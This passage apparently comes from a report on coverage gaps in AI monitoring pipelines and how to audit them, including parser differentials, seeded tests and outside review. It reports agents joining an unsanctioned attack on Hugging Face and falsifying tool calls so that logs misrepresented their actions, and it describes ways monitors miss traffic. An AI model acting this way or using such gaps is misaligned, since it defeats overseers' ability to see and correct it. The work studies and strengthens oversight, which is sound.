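|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android packages | Signature verifier | Installer | Both pick the same file from the archive | No, the signature check passed | One parser for both |
| Network traffic | Intrusion detector | Target machine | Both accept the same packets | No, the detector raised no alarm | Normalisers and profiles of each target |
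| Web requests | Firewall or proxy | Web server | Both end the request at the same byte | No, the firewall passed the request | A rule on which length header takes precedence |
| Mail attachments | Mail filter | Recipient's mail program | The filter finds every attachment the recipient can open | No, the message arrived as clean | Some filters flag ambiguous messages |
| Reordered source code | Code editor | Compiler | The screen shows the stored order | Rarely, as odd colouring | Warnings in editors and compilers |
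| iPhone app permissions | One Apple XML parser | Another Apple XML parser | All the parsers treat comments alike | No, the phone accepted the forged permissions | Proposed: build every parser from one grammar |
| Signed PDFs | Signer's viewer | Verifier's viewer | Later changes don't alter what the signer saw | No, the signature still appeared valid | Many viewers remove unused objects before signing, which stops some attacks |
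| Tool results in Cursor | Cursor | AI model | Every result has ordinary content | No error, though the user saw the data | Cursor's staff are tracking it |
| Google's ADK for Go | Tracing code | AI agent | An upgrade keeps conversations in the trace | No, token counts kept arriving | No confirmed fix |
| Anthropic's feedback platforms | Classifiers, switched off | AI models | The setting affects only internal use | No, the setting also stopped the logging | Classifiers on, and a scan of old messages |
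| Scores for a small AI model | Scoring script | Researchers | The field name has an underscore | Yes, as 0% accuracy | A more tolerant parser |

Somebody has to craft the input in the first seven cases, from Android packages to signed PDFs. The other four arose in ordinary use.

An attacker looks for the rare input on which two parsers disagree, so normal traffic reveals little about the danger. For example, the tool-call parsers that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested never disagreed on harmless inputs. A mail filter that misreads one ordinary message in ten million covers 99.99999% of ordinary mail, but an attacker who knows the fault can make it misread every message they send. To hold against attackers, a specification must cover every input that the monitored program will accept, including inputs nobody has sent yet.

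A configuration or version change opens a gap on a particular day for all traffic of some kind, without anyone choosing the input. The ADK upgrade removed the conversation from every span, and Anthropic's setting left 133 million exchanges unchecked. Stating how many conversations the monitor should receive each day would have been enough to expose both problems, which a better theory of parsing would have missed. The two kinds of failure can also combine, because an attacker who learns that an upgrade opened a gap can use it without crafting a special input.

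The remedy depends mainly on who controls the software. Android's developers maintained both parsers, so they could drop one, but a mail filter's developers can't choose the recipient's mail program.

### Complete mediation

Anderson (1972) gave an early statement of what complete checking requires in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force. He considered computers shared by people with different security clearances. Some users could write their own programs, so the designers had to assume that one of them would attack the system from inside. Anderson recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

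The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. If the system suspends checking for some programs, Anderson treats those programs as part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to test.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed this standard. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Even if the operating system is counted as the checker, it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered far too many to test completely.

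Computer scientists have used the term "complete mediation" since 1975 for the rule that a system must check every access to every object. The rule applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal use. Under this rule, stored results of earlier checks are also suspect, because someone may have changed the permissions since then.

AI monitoring has had gaps in these unusual states. Anthropic's monitoring work overlooked evaluations, and a filter that drops incomplete runs excludes crashed runs. Anderson's treatment of exempt programs also broadens what counts as the monitor, so the code that sorts traffic into sampling rates, and any setting that can turn off logging, would need the same protection and testing as the monitor.

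A reference monitor acts before an access happens, whereas a transcript monitor reads about an action after it happens. For a transcript monitor, the closest equivalent to complete mediation is a guarantee that every action leaves a record and that the record reaches the monitor unaltered. That guarantee depends largely on the logging code. If that code crashes and the agent keeps running, as Vercel's AI SDK allows, mediation is incomplete, however well the monitor interprets the records it receives.

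AI monitors can't meet the size requirement, because nobody can test a large language model on every input. The code that records, selects and formats transcripts could more realistically meet it, and most of the coverage gaps arise in that code. Anderson was pessimistic about adding security to a finished system, and AI monitoring faces a similar problem because many monitors depend on traces and hooks that other developers designed for debugging.

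*Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) argues that software can check some rules on a finished record that it can't enforce live. Suppose an airline requires a manager to approve every large refund at some point after the agent grants it. A monitor with the finished record only has to look for the approval. A live enforcer has to act when the refund arrives. If it lets the refund through, the approval may never come, but if it blocks the refund, it may interfere with a run that would have followed the rule.

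This result holds only if the enforcer is not allowed to delay anything, which Alpay and Alpay assume. A real payment system could hold the refund until the manager approved it, but the customer would have to wait.

### Inputs as a formal language

Complete mediation ensures that the monitor receives every item, but the monitor could still parse an item differently from the program that acts on it. Language-theoretic security addresses this mismatch.

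*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, describes a method in which developers define the acceptable inputs with a grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid input and no others. They keep the grammar as simple as they can. A dedicated parser checks the whole input against the grammar before any other code uses it. If any part is invalid, the program rejects the whole input, because attackers can exploit code that drops or repairs only the bad part. If a program has to support faulty software, its developers should add the faulty input format to the grammar so that reviewers can see what the program accepts.

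Many programs instead scatter checks through the code that processes the input. Momot and colleagues examined 47 security flaws that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that their approach would have prevented 35 of them, or 74%. They advocate the method and made this estimate in hindsight. It also covers security flaws in general, few of which may have involved a monitor.

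The main argument for simple grammars comes from the difficulty of comparing parsers. Let *L*(*G*) be the set of inputs that grammar *G* accepts. Parsers that follow grammars *G* and *H* accept the same inputs only if

*L*(*G*) = *L*(*H*).

A program can always determine whether two grammars accept exactly the same inputs if both are regular. Regular grammars can describe a date or a booking number but not unlimited nesting. A program can also do this for deterministic context-free grammars, which allow nesting but never require the parser to guess which rule applies. For context-free grammars in general, the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every pair.

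People can still prove that particular pairs of grammars are equivalent. A program can also try every input in order of length, and if the two grammars differ, it will eventually find an input that only one of them accepts. But if they are equivalent, the search never ends, so no amount of testing can confirm it. A team with two complicated parsers may therefore never know whether they match.

A monitor has to accept the same inputs and extract the same fields and values as the program that acts on them. For example, Android's verifier and installer could both accept an archive but take different files from it.

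Small features can make a format more complex than context-free. Bratus, Patterson and Shubina (2015), in *The Bugs We Have to Kill*, say that JSON would be context-free if it didn't require the names in an object to be unique. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, classify formats with length fields, such as HTTP's Content-Length, as not context-free, because a value in one part determines the structure of another.

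Sassaman and colleagues apply this to intrusion detection. For complex formats, nobody has a general way to check that a detector parses input the same way as the system it protects. They conclude that adding such a detector to a vulnerable system is not a viable solution. That conclusion seems too strong for AI monitoring, where the monitor mostly looks for bad conduct in messages that ordinary software formatted. But their argument strengthens the case for giving the monitor the same parsed object that the tool runs on.

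A grammar also can't guarantee that a program will handle valid input properly. Ali and colleagues describe a correctly formatted picture that made some Android phones restart endlessly when set as wallpaper, because converting the colours of one pixel caused an overflow. Signed PDFs have a different weakness, since an attacker can make changes after signing that the format allows, so that the verifier sees a different page from the one the signer approved. Ali and colleagues mention a stricter remedy, rejecting any document with later changes other than new signatures, but this would also stop people from filling in an approved form.

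For AI transcripts, a grammar can define the fields of a tool result but not the meaning of the sentences in those fields. Adoption is another difficulty. As far as Ali and colleagues knew in 2021, few developers used the method, and nobody had studied how usable its tools were.

A web server can prevent harm by rejecting a malformed request, but when a monitor reads a malformed record after the fact, the action has already happened. The monitor has to report the record as unread, because discarding it would create a new coverage gap.

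### When HTTP parsers must agree

Developers can sometimes avoid comparing parsers by allowing only messages that the parsers are guaranteed to interpret the same way. Alpay and Alpay prove a result of this kind about where an HTTP/1.1 message ends.

In the model, each parser has a rule for choosing between chunked encoding and Content-Length. If the chosen method doesn't give a valid length, the parser ends the message straight after the headers. A parser is admissible if it recognises every correctly written chunked header.

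The result is that all admissible parsers find the same boundary when a message has at most one framing mechanism, meaning one way of marking its length. There are three possibilities:

- With no framing mechanism, every parser ends the message after the headers.
- With only a Content-Length, every parser counts the same number of bytes.
- With only a standard chunked header, every parser recognises it and stops at the same final chunk.

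If two admissible parsers disagree about a message, the message must contain both mechanisms. But a message can contain both without causing disagreement, because the two mechanisms can mark the same byte.

The result is useful because a firewall can check the condition on each message without a profile of the server behind it. It also supports the HTTP standard's ban on sending both headers, and suggests that a server loses much more safety margin by accepting such messages than by rejecting them.

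The guarantee holds only if the server's parser is admissible. The model also assumes that every parser reads a Content-Length as the same number, which leaves out repeated and malformed headers. It covers only where the message ends. The firewall bypasses that Akhavani and colleagues found occurred because the firewall and the server parsed the body's contents differently, which could happen in a message with a single, valid length.

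### Fields that the schema doesn't list

A specification must also state what happens when a record contains an unexpected field. The published choices are to reject the record, flag it, preserve the field or ignore the field. The last column applies each choice to the airline's refund tool after its maker adds the amount field.

| Policy | Published example | Effect on the refund record |
|---|---|---|
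| Reject | Momot and colleagues' method, and an option in Pydantic | An error reveals the change, but the monitor loses the whole event unless the raw record survives |
| Flag | MIME-tools, for repeated structural headers | Somebody can learn of the change if they read the flags |
| Preserve | Another option in Pydantic | The amount stays in storage, though later code may leave it out of the monitor's prompt |
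| Ignore | Pydantic's default | The amount disappears and the record still looks valid |

Rejecting a record that contains an unknown field is the safest policy for a program that is about to act, but it can be the worst for a log. If a new field holds the amount of a refund, ignoring the field loses only the amount, while rejecting the record without keeping a copy loses the whole record of the refund. Developers can also combine policies, for instance by preserving an unknown field and flagging it.

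*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), an advisory document from the Internet Architecture Board, distinguishes planned extensions from tolerance of errors. If a protocol's rules specify how to treat new elements, those elements are no longer unexpected, and everyone can predict how older software will handle them. Ignoring unknown fields can then be correct.

A monitor can miss information that the agent has even when both follow the protocol's rules. If both ignore a field, neither has information that the other lacks. The gap appears when the agent's software is updated to use the field and the monitor still ignores it.

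### The argument for tolerant parsing

The best-known defence of lenient software is the advice in a 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol that developers should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Thomson and Schinazi point out that the sentence before it gave the reason, that people might interpret the specification differently. Specifications always have flaws, and a usable protocol is worth more than a perfect document. Tolerance let the early internet grow while its developers found the mistakes.

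A version from 1996 added that a program in doubt should "discard faulty input silently". In a monitor, that would create a coverage gap.

Thomson and Schinazi reply that tolerance makes errors permanent. If existing programs accept a faulty message, the developer whose software sent it may never learn of the fault. Other developers then have to support the fault, and eventually new software can't work without doing so. Thomson and Schinazi give the example of some TLS servers that closed the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension. These servers were so common that developers of client software had to avoid ending the message that way.

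Their alternative is active maintenance. Programs should raise errors in conditions the specification doesn't cover, so that somebody notices, and the community should then correct the software or the specification. They limit this advice to software that people can update. The board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some people in the standards community doubted that the advice applied in every situation.

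Thomson and Schinazi also describe a strict rule that failed. Networks use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which routes are available. Its 2006 standard required a network to reset the whole session after an invalid update, but many developers didn't implement this. Their software often treated only the affected route as withdrawn. A 2015 standard documented this milder practice and set mandatory actions for different errors. A lenient standard can therefore still specify how software must respond to errors.

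Strictness can also make features unusable. Bratus and colleagues write that the Internet Protocol's early designers considered its optional header fields essential. By 2015, many firewalls treated any packet with such fields as suspicious or dropped it, partly because the code that parsed them had caused so many crashes. Bratus and colleagues see a benefit in the resulting simpler format, but anyone with a legitimate use for the fields lost them without a decision by any standards body.

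An AI company that maintains both its agents and their monitor can fix faults on either side, so strict parsing is practical for those agents. The company has less control over tools from other developers. If one of those tools changes its format, a strict parser will reject its records, and the monitor may stop covering the tool when the company knows least about it.

### Choosing a unit and a denominator

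Even a precise parsing rule doesn't determine how to measure coverage. Suppose a support agent's log for one day is 200 megabytes and contains 1,000 sessions, of which 800 are short, at 50 kilobytes each, and 200 are long, at 800 kilobytes each. To save money, the monitor reads each short session in full but only the first 100 kilobytes of each long one. The agent granted 250 refunds, 100 of them in short sessions and 150 near the end of long ones.

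| What the percentage counts | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that the monitor opened | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 | 100% |
| Sessions that it read in full | 800 ÷ 1,000 | 80% |
| Bytes that it read | (40 + 20) ÷ 200 megabytes | 30% |
| Refunds that it read | 100 ÷ 250 | 40% |

All four figures are correct, so the airline could truthfully report that it monitors 100% of sessions while its monitor misses 60% of refunds. Measuring coverage in bytes can also be misleading, because one large image can contain more bytes than hundreds of messages. Reading that image would raise the percentage without covering any more refunds.

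The denominator matters as much as the unit. If the agent also ran 250 sessions that no system logged, the monitor opened 1,000 of 1,250 sessions, or 80%, and read 64% in full. Nobody can correct the byte figure this way, because the lengths of the missing sessions are unknown. To discover that the denominator was wrong, the airline would need a count from outside the log, such as the number of sessions its customers started.

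To interpret a published coverage figure such as OpenAI's 99.9%, a reader needs to know the unit being counted, what counts as a monitor having read a unit, and where the total came from.

### Privacy, cost and availability

An operator could require every byte of every session to reach the monitor, but keeping full records conflicts with privacy, which is the main reason OpenTelemetry leaves messages out of traces by default. A check that scans content as it passes and stores nothing would expose less, but if the check was later found to have been off, nobody could review what it missed. Anthropic, for example, could scan eleven months of contractors' messages only because it had kept them.

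Storing a transcript is much cheaper than having a large model read it. In the part of Anthropic's traffic where the monitor reads 0.2% of items, reading everything would take 500 times as many model calls. A company can therefore reasonably aim to record everything and read only part of it, provided it reports separately how much it records and how much it reads.

Incomplete checking also has costs. In 1972 the Air Force couldn't trust a shared computer to keep its users apart, so it paid for separate machines, protected terminals and clearances for people who didn't otherwise need them. In a forecast that supported a research budget, Anderson estimated that solving the problem might cut the cost of running computers with classified data by 20 to 40%. AI companies may face a similar choice if they have to keep agents away from sensitive systems that they can't monitor.

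Availability is the hardest to reconcile with complete mediation. If the airline's agent keeps working when its logger fails, it can pay refunds that leave no record. The airline might stop refunds until the logger works again but let the agent keep answering questions about departure times. That would be a sensible compromise, but the airline would have to list the unlogged answers as an exemption from complete mediation and leave them out of any claim to complete coverage.

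## How coverage can be audited

Auditing coverage requires evidence from outside the monitor's own pipeline, such as a second count, a second parser's output or an item planted in advance.

### Reconciling counts

Reconciliation compares how many items a system produced with how many its log recorded, how many the parser could read and how many the monitor judged. Accountants do much the same when they check a company's books against its bank statements. For the airline's refunds, the first count could come from the payment processor's statement, which is independent of the log. The figures below are invented.

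| Stage | Source of the count | Refunds in one month | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | Payment processor's statement | 3,000 | |
| Recorded | Agent's log | 2,940 | 60 |
| Parsed, with an amount | Stored records | 2,910 | 30 |
| Judged | Monitor's verdicts | 2,619 | 291 |

The monitor judged 87.3% of the refunds. Most of the rest were lost after parsing, so the airline should first look at how it selects records for the monitor.

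Totals can agree by accident. If the logging code missed 60 refunds and recorded 60 others twice, the log would still contain 3,000 entries and the airline would see no problem. Matching each refund by its booking number would reveal both faults. Zeek's capture-loss estimate also matches individual items, by looking for the data that each acknowledgement refers to.

Many kinds of agent activity have no second record, like a bank statement, to check against, but one sometimes exists by chance. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts and a copy of the board. They picked 100 messages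 at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one.

They concluded from this that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it. Most of the transcripts were missing a little, partly because the agents' containers (the isolated environments in which they ran commands) had reset, and some ended early. An agent's transcript may therefore not include everything the agent did. A sample of 100 messages also gives only a rough estimate. If the investigators had found 90 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 94%.

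The copy of the board was incomplete too. OpenAI estimated that the copy held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same internal system. Agents had also passed some information through outside services. An item missing from both records would not have affected the comparison.

Reconciliation also can't show that a record is accurate, because a falsified tool call still counts as one entry. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified tool calls as experiments, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran.

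Matching is much easier if the log has identifiers and times. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't restore those within the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues had to build their own method of estimating them. Recording the time of each action as the agents ran would have added almost no overhead.

### Differential testing

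Two programs can receive the same number of items and still parse them differently. In differential testing, a tester looks for such differences by giving the same inputs to two or more parsers and comparing the results. The tester doesn't need to know the correct results in advance, which helps when a format has no specification.

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving data, and developers use it for many machine-learning models. A pickle file is a program that runs when someone loads it, so a malicious file can run an attacker's code. Hugging Face and other sites use scanners to look for malicious pickle files.

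*PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) compared the three pickle implementations that come with Python. Two load files, and of these one is written in Python and the other in C for speed. The third only lists a file's instructions so that other software can analyse them. As in the Android flaw, different code checks and loads the file. All the public scanners the researchers knew of use the third implementation, while the user's computer loads the file with one of the other two.

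The researchers' tool, PickleFuzzer, generates valid pickle files at random. Because no specification exists, they wrote the grammar for these files by studying the three implementations. PickleFuzzer gives each file to all three and checks whether some report an error while others accept it. It also compares what is in memory at the end for the two that load files.

In a week-long run, more than 42 million generated files produced a disagreement about errors, and about 1,500 produced a difference in memory. These came down to 13 distinct discrepancies, all of which appeared within the first six minutes. A second, 12-hour run with larger files found one more. Python's maintainers had responded as follows by the time the paper came out.

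| Response | Discrepancies | Number that could get a malicious file past a scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 3 |
| Not fixed | 3 | 0 |
| Still open | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 4 |

Some fixes would have needed extra checks that the maintainers didn't think were worth adding, and others were waiting in a long queue of reports. Without a specification, it was often unclear which implementation should change. A bug-bounty platform accepted the four security problems and paid $750 for them.

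Applegate and Kellas also had a researcher who hadn't seen the tool's results audit the code by hand for about 60 hours. The researcher found 14 discrepancies too, but only ten were the same, so the two searches together found 18. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and their simplest formula gives

14 × 14 ÷ 10 = 19.6,

which suggests that one or two discrepancies escaped both searches. The true number is probably higher. The formula assumes that the searches were independent, whereas a conspicuous discrepancy is easier for both a person and a program to find.

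PickleFuzzer's long run continued for almost a week after its last discovery, yet the tool missed four discrepancies that the human auditor found. With no other evidence, a team might have concluded that nothing was left to find. All four discrepancies depended on values that the tool seldom or never generated. It also generates only valid files, so its results don't show how the three implementations treat malformed ones.

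Web addresses have the opposite problem to pickle, because two competing standards define them. In *dippy_gram*, Kallus and Smith (2023) tested six parsers written in Python. They started with 200 addresses from a browser project's test suite and altered them over many rounds. Earlier tools of this kind had compared only whether each program accepted an input. Theirs also compared the fields each parser extracted, since two parsers can accept the same address but extract different website names from it. When the paper appeared, maintainers had patched four of the bugs it reported, two of them in Python's standard library, and were reviewing many others.

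A disagreement between two of these parsers isn't always a bug, because each may be following a different standard. Comparing them also can't reveal an error they all share. For example, all six accepted an address containing a character that both standards forbid.

An AI company could audit a monitor's coverage by passing the same tool results through the agent's parser and the monitor's, then comparing the fields. Running the comparison on each day's real traffic would catch ordinary changes, such as a tool that starts to return a new field. Generated inputs would be better for finding rare disagreements that an attacker might look for. Both approaches require access to both parsers, so an outside auditor who has only the monitor's code can't run the test.

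### Seeded tests

A seeded test checks the whole pipeline. A tester plants an item that the monitor should flag, then finds out whether it reached the monitor and whether the monitor flagged it.

A test covers only the steps after the point where the test case enters the system. If the airline pastes a suspicious refund straight into the monitor's prompt, it tests only the monitor's judgement. If a test customer obtains the refund from the real agent, the test also checks whether the record reaches the monitor intact after logging, storage, selection and conversion to text.

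Suppose a tester plants 300 independent items and the pipeline misses none. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^300. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a monitor catches all 300 planted items, its miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. When no items are missed, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number planted, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items. A single miss among 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

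The planted items have to be independent for this to work. Planting 300 copies of one transcript with the names changed is closer to one test than to 300, because a parsing fault that affects one copy will probably affect them all.

The limit also applies only to the mix of items that the tester planted. If the 300 items consist of 30 in each of ten formats, catching all 30 in one format still allows a miss rate of up to 9.5% for that format. The test gives no information about formats that the tester didn't include. If a tenth of real bad items arrive in such a format and the parser drops them all, the pipeline misses at least 10% of bad items despite a perfect test score.

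In the part of Anthropic's traffic where the monitor samples only 0.2% of items, it would read an average of 0.6 of the 300 planted ones. A tester could exempt planted items from sampling to test the other stages, but would then have to report the sampling rate alongside the result.

### GovAI's criticism of current tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to include the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from an AI governance research organisation, concludes that outsiders can't judge from the published results how well either company's offline monitoring works overall.

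Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks. Later filters can discard some of the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic does not report how many reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

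GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

- report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review
- report the share of those that reviewers escalate
- report the time between an attack and its detection
- make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for.

Reporting coverage by type of deployment would show whether a high overall figure hides a type that the company barely monitors. The shares sent to review and escalated would show losses after the monitor's verdict, which could be large. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80%. They add that, by its own account, the company hasn't extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages, and that it sometimes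 updates filters without measuring the effect on the share of attacks caught. If a monitor flags 80% of attacks, the filters keep 75% of those and reviewers escalate 90% of the rest, the pipeline escalates

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.54,

or 54%. The 80% would still be an accurate figure for the monitor. The 75% and 90% are invented, because Anthropic hasn't published the real ones.

Realistic attacks are the hardest of the five to achieve, because a company has no examples of what its model would do if it were misaligned before it deploys the model. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) keeps the agent and the monitor fixed and examines how the measured miss rate changes with the choice of synthetic attacks.

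Testing coverage requires much less realism than testing a monitor's judgement. To check whether records reach the monitor, a tester can plant a harmless item with a unique label, which only needs to match the format of real traffic. A company could run such tests every day on every route into its monitor, and save its realistic attacks for testing judgement. The daily tests would have caught the setting that disconnected Anthropic's classifiers from its feedback platforms, as long as somebody had thought to include those platforms.

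### Rescanning old records

A team that has found a gap can look for what passed through it by rescanning, which means running a repaired or newer monitor over stored records. Anthropic did this with contractors' messages and with its old evaluation transcripts. Unlike seeded tests, which estimate how a pipeline treats planted items, a rescan can find real items that the pipeline missed.

A rescan can recover missing data only from records saved before the step that lost it. If the schema dropped the refund amount before storage, scanning the stored records again won't recover it, and a repaired parser will help only if the company kept the tool's original output.

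A rescan can be expensive, and it can miss things even when the records are complete. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 in API credits over six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

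Deleting raw records early protects privacy, but a monitoring gap can last longer than a short retention period. If Anthropic had kept its contractors' messages for only 30 days, the period it wants for customer data, a scan on the day the eleven-month gap closed would have covered about 9% of the gap.

A company could delete the text after a fixed period but keep the counts, identifiers and digests. It could then still reconcile totals and confirm that a saved file was the original, but it couldn't rescan the text. It could instead keep full records only for the riskiest traffic, such as work on sensitive clusters, or for records that the parser reported as faulty. If it kept only the faulty records, it would still delete content that the parser had misread without reporting an error. Keeping a small random sample of all records would give a later auditor at least something to check.

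### Review by outsiders

All these methods require access to the pipeline, and the company decides who gets it. Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to that of employees who do comparable work. To check coverage, they suggest that evaluators examine:

- the live pipeline, by running agent traffic through it to see whether the monitor receives it
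- the company's figures for monitored and exempt traffic
- the rules that send traffic to stronger or weaker monitors
- the code that identifies where traffic came from
- a sample of transcripts.

Outside evaluators can run traffic through the live pipeline as a seeded test that the company doesn't control. A copy of the pipeline built for them might not be enough, because internal systems change constantly and the evaluators would have trouble confirming that the copy matched.

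METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 is evidence that this kind of access matters. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that the monitoring missed sub-agents' calls entirely. It also found that a small configuration change could make the pipeline misidentify an agent's traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

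OpenAI's 99.9% figure for coding traffic left out the cybersecurity evaluations in which the attack on Hugging Face began. The company's monitors for models' reasoning didn't run on those evaluations. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

Partial access can also distort what reviewers see. Wijk and colleagues began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They couldn't tell from that sample how many agents had used the message board without joining the attack. They asked for a more complete set, and OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board. The investigators spent six days on site instead of the planned two, but they still couldn't query the main model involved or take data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure.

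Findings from such reviews go out of date as companies change their monitoring. The pilot at Anthropic took one person three weeks and covered only some of the company's monitoring systems. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the text and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

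The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it could expose participating companies to legal and reputational risks that other companies would avoid.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its use, for example in hiring or as part of a medical device, so an AI company's internal coding agent wouldn't necessarily qualify.

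The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. This requirement doesn't set a share of events that must be logged, or require anyone to measure that share. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

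Developers may not agree on what kinds of event matter. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks, the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough to comply. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which these logs may not reveal.

Developers also have longer to comply than the EU AI Act first allowed. Most obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. Under the act, the date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate is now 2 August 2028.

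The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the changes. Those standards are meant to help developers comply, so they are a natural place to define a complete log. The European Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, providers still need a plan, but the Commission must instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

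Existing technical conventions don't fill the gap either, since OpenTelemetry's make message content optional.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement.

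The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

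These are substantial powers, but the audit measures compliance with the developer's obligations under the act, and the act's audit section doesn't define monitoring coverage or require the developer to log its agents' activity. The developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use and from models that get around oversight. How strictly an auditor can test coverage therefore depends largely on what the developer chose to promise in that framework. If the developer committed to monitoring 99% of internal tool calls, counted against an independent record, the auditor can compare the monitored calls with that record. If it committed only to monitoring internal use, it could comply with very low coverage.

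Other duties in the Illinois act also depend on what the developer knows or keeps. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so the 72 hours may never begin if no monitor or person notices the incident. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but the audit section sets no retention period for the transcripts that a later auditor would need to check the report's findings.
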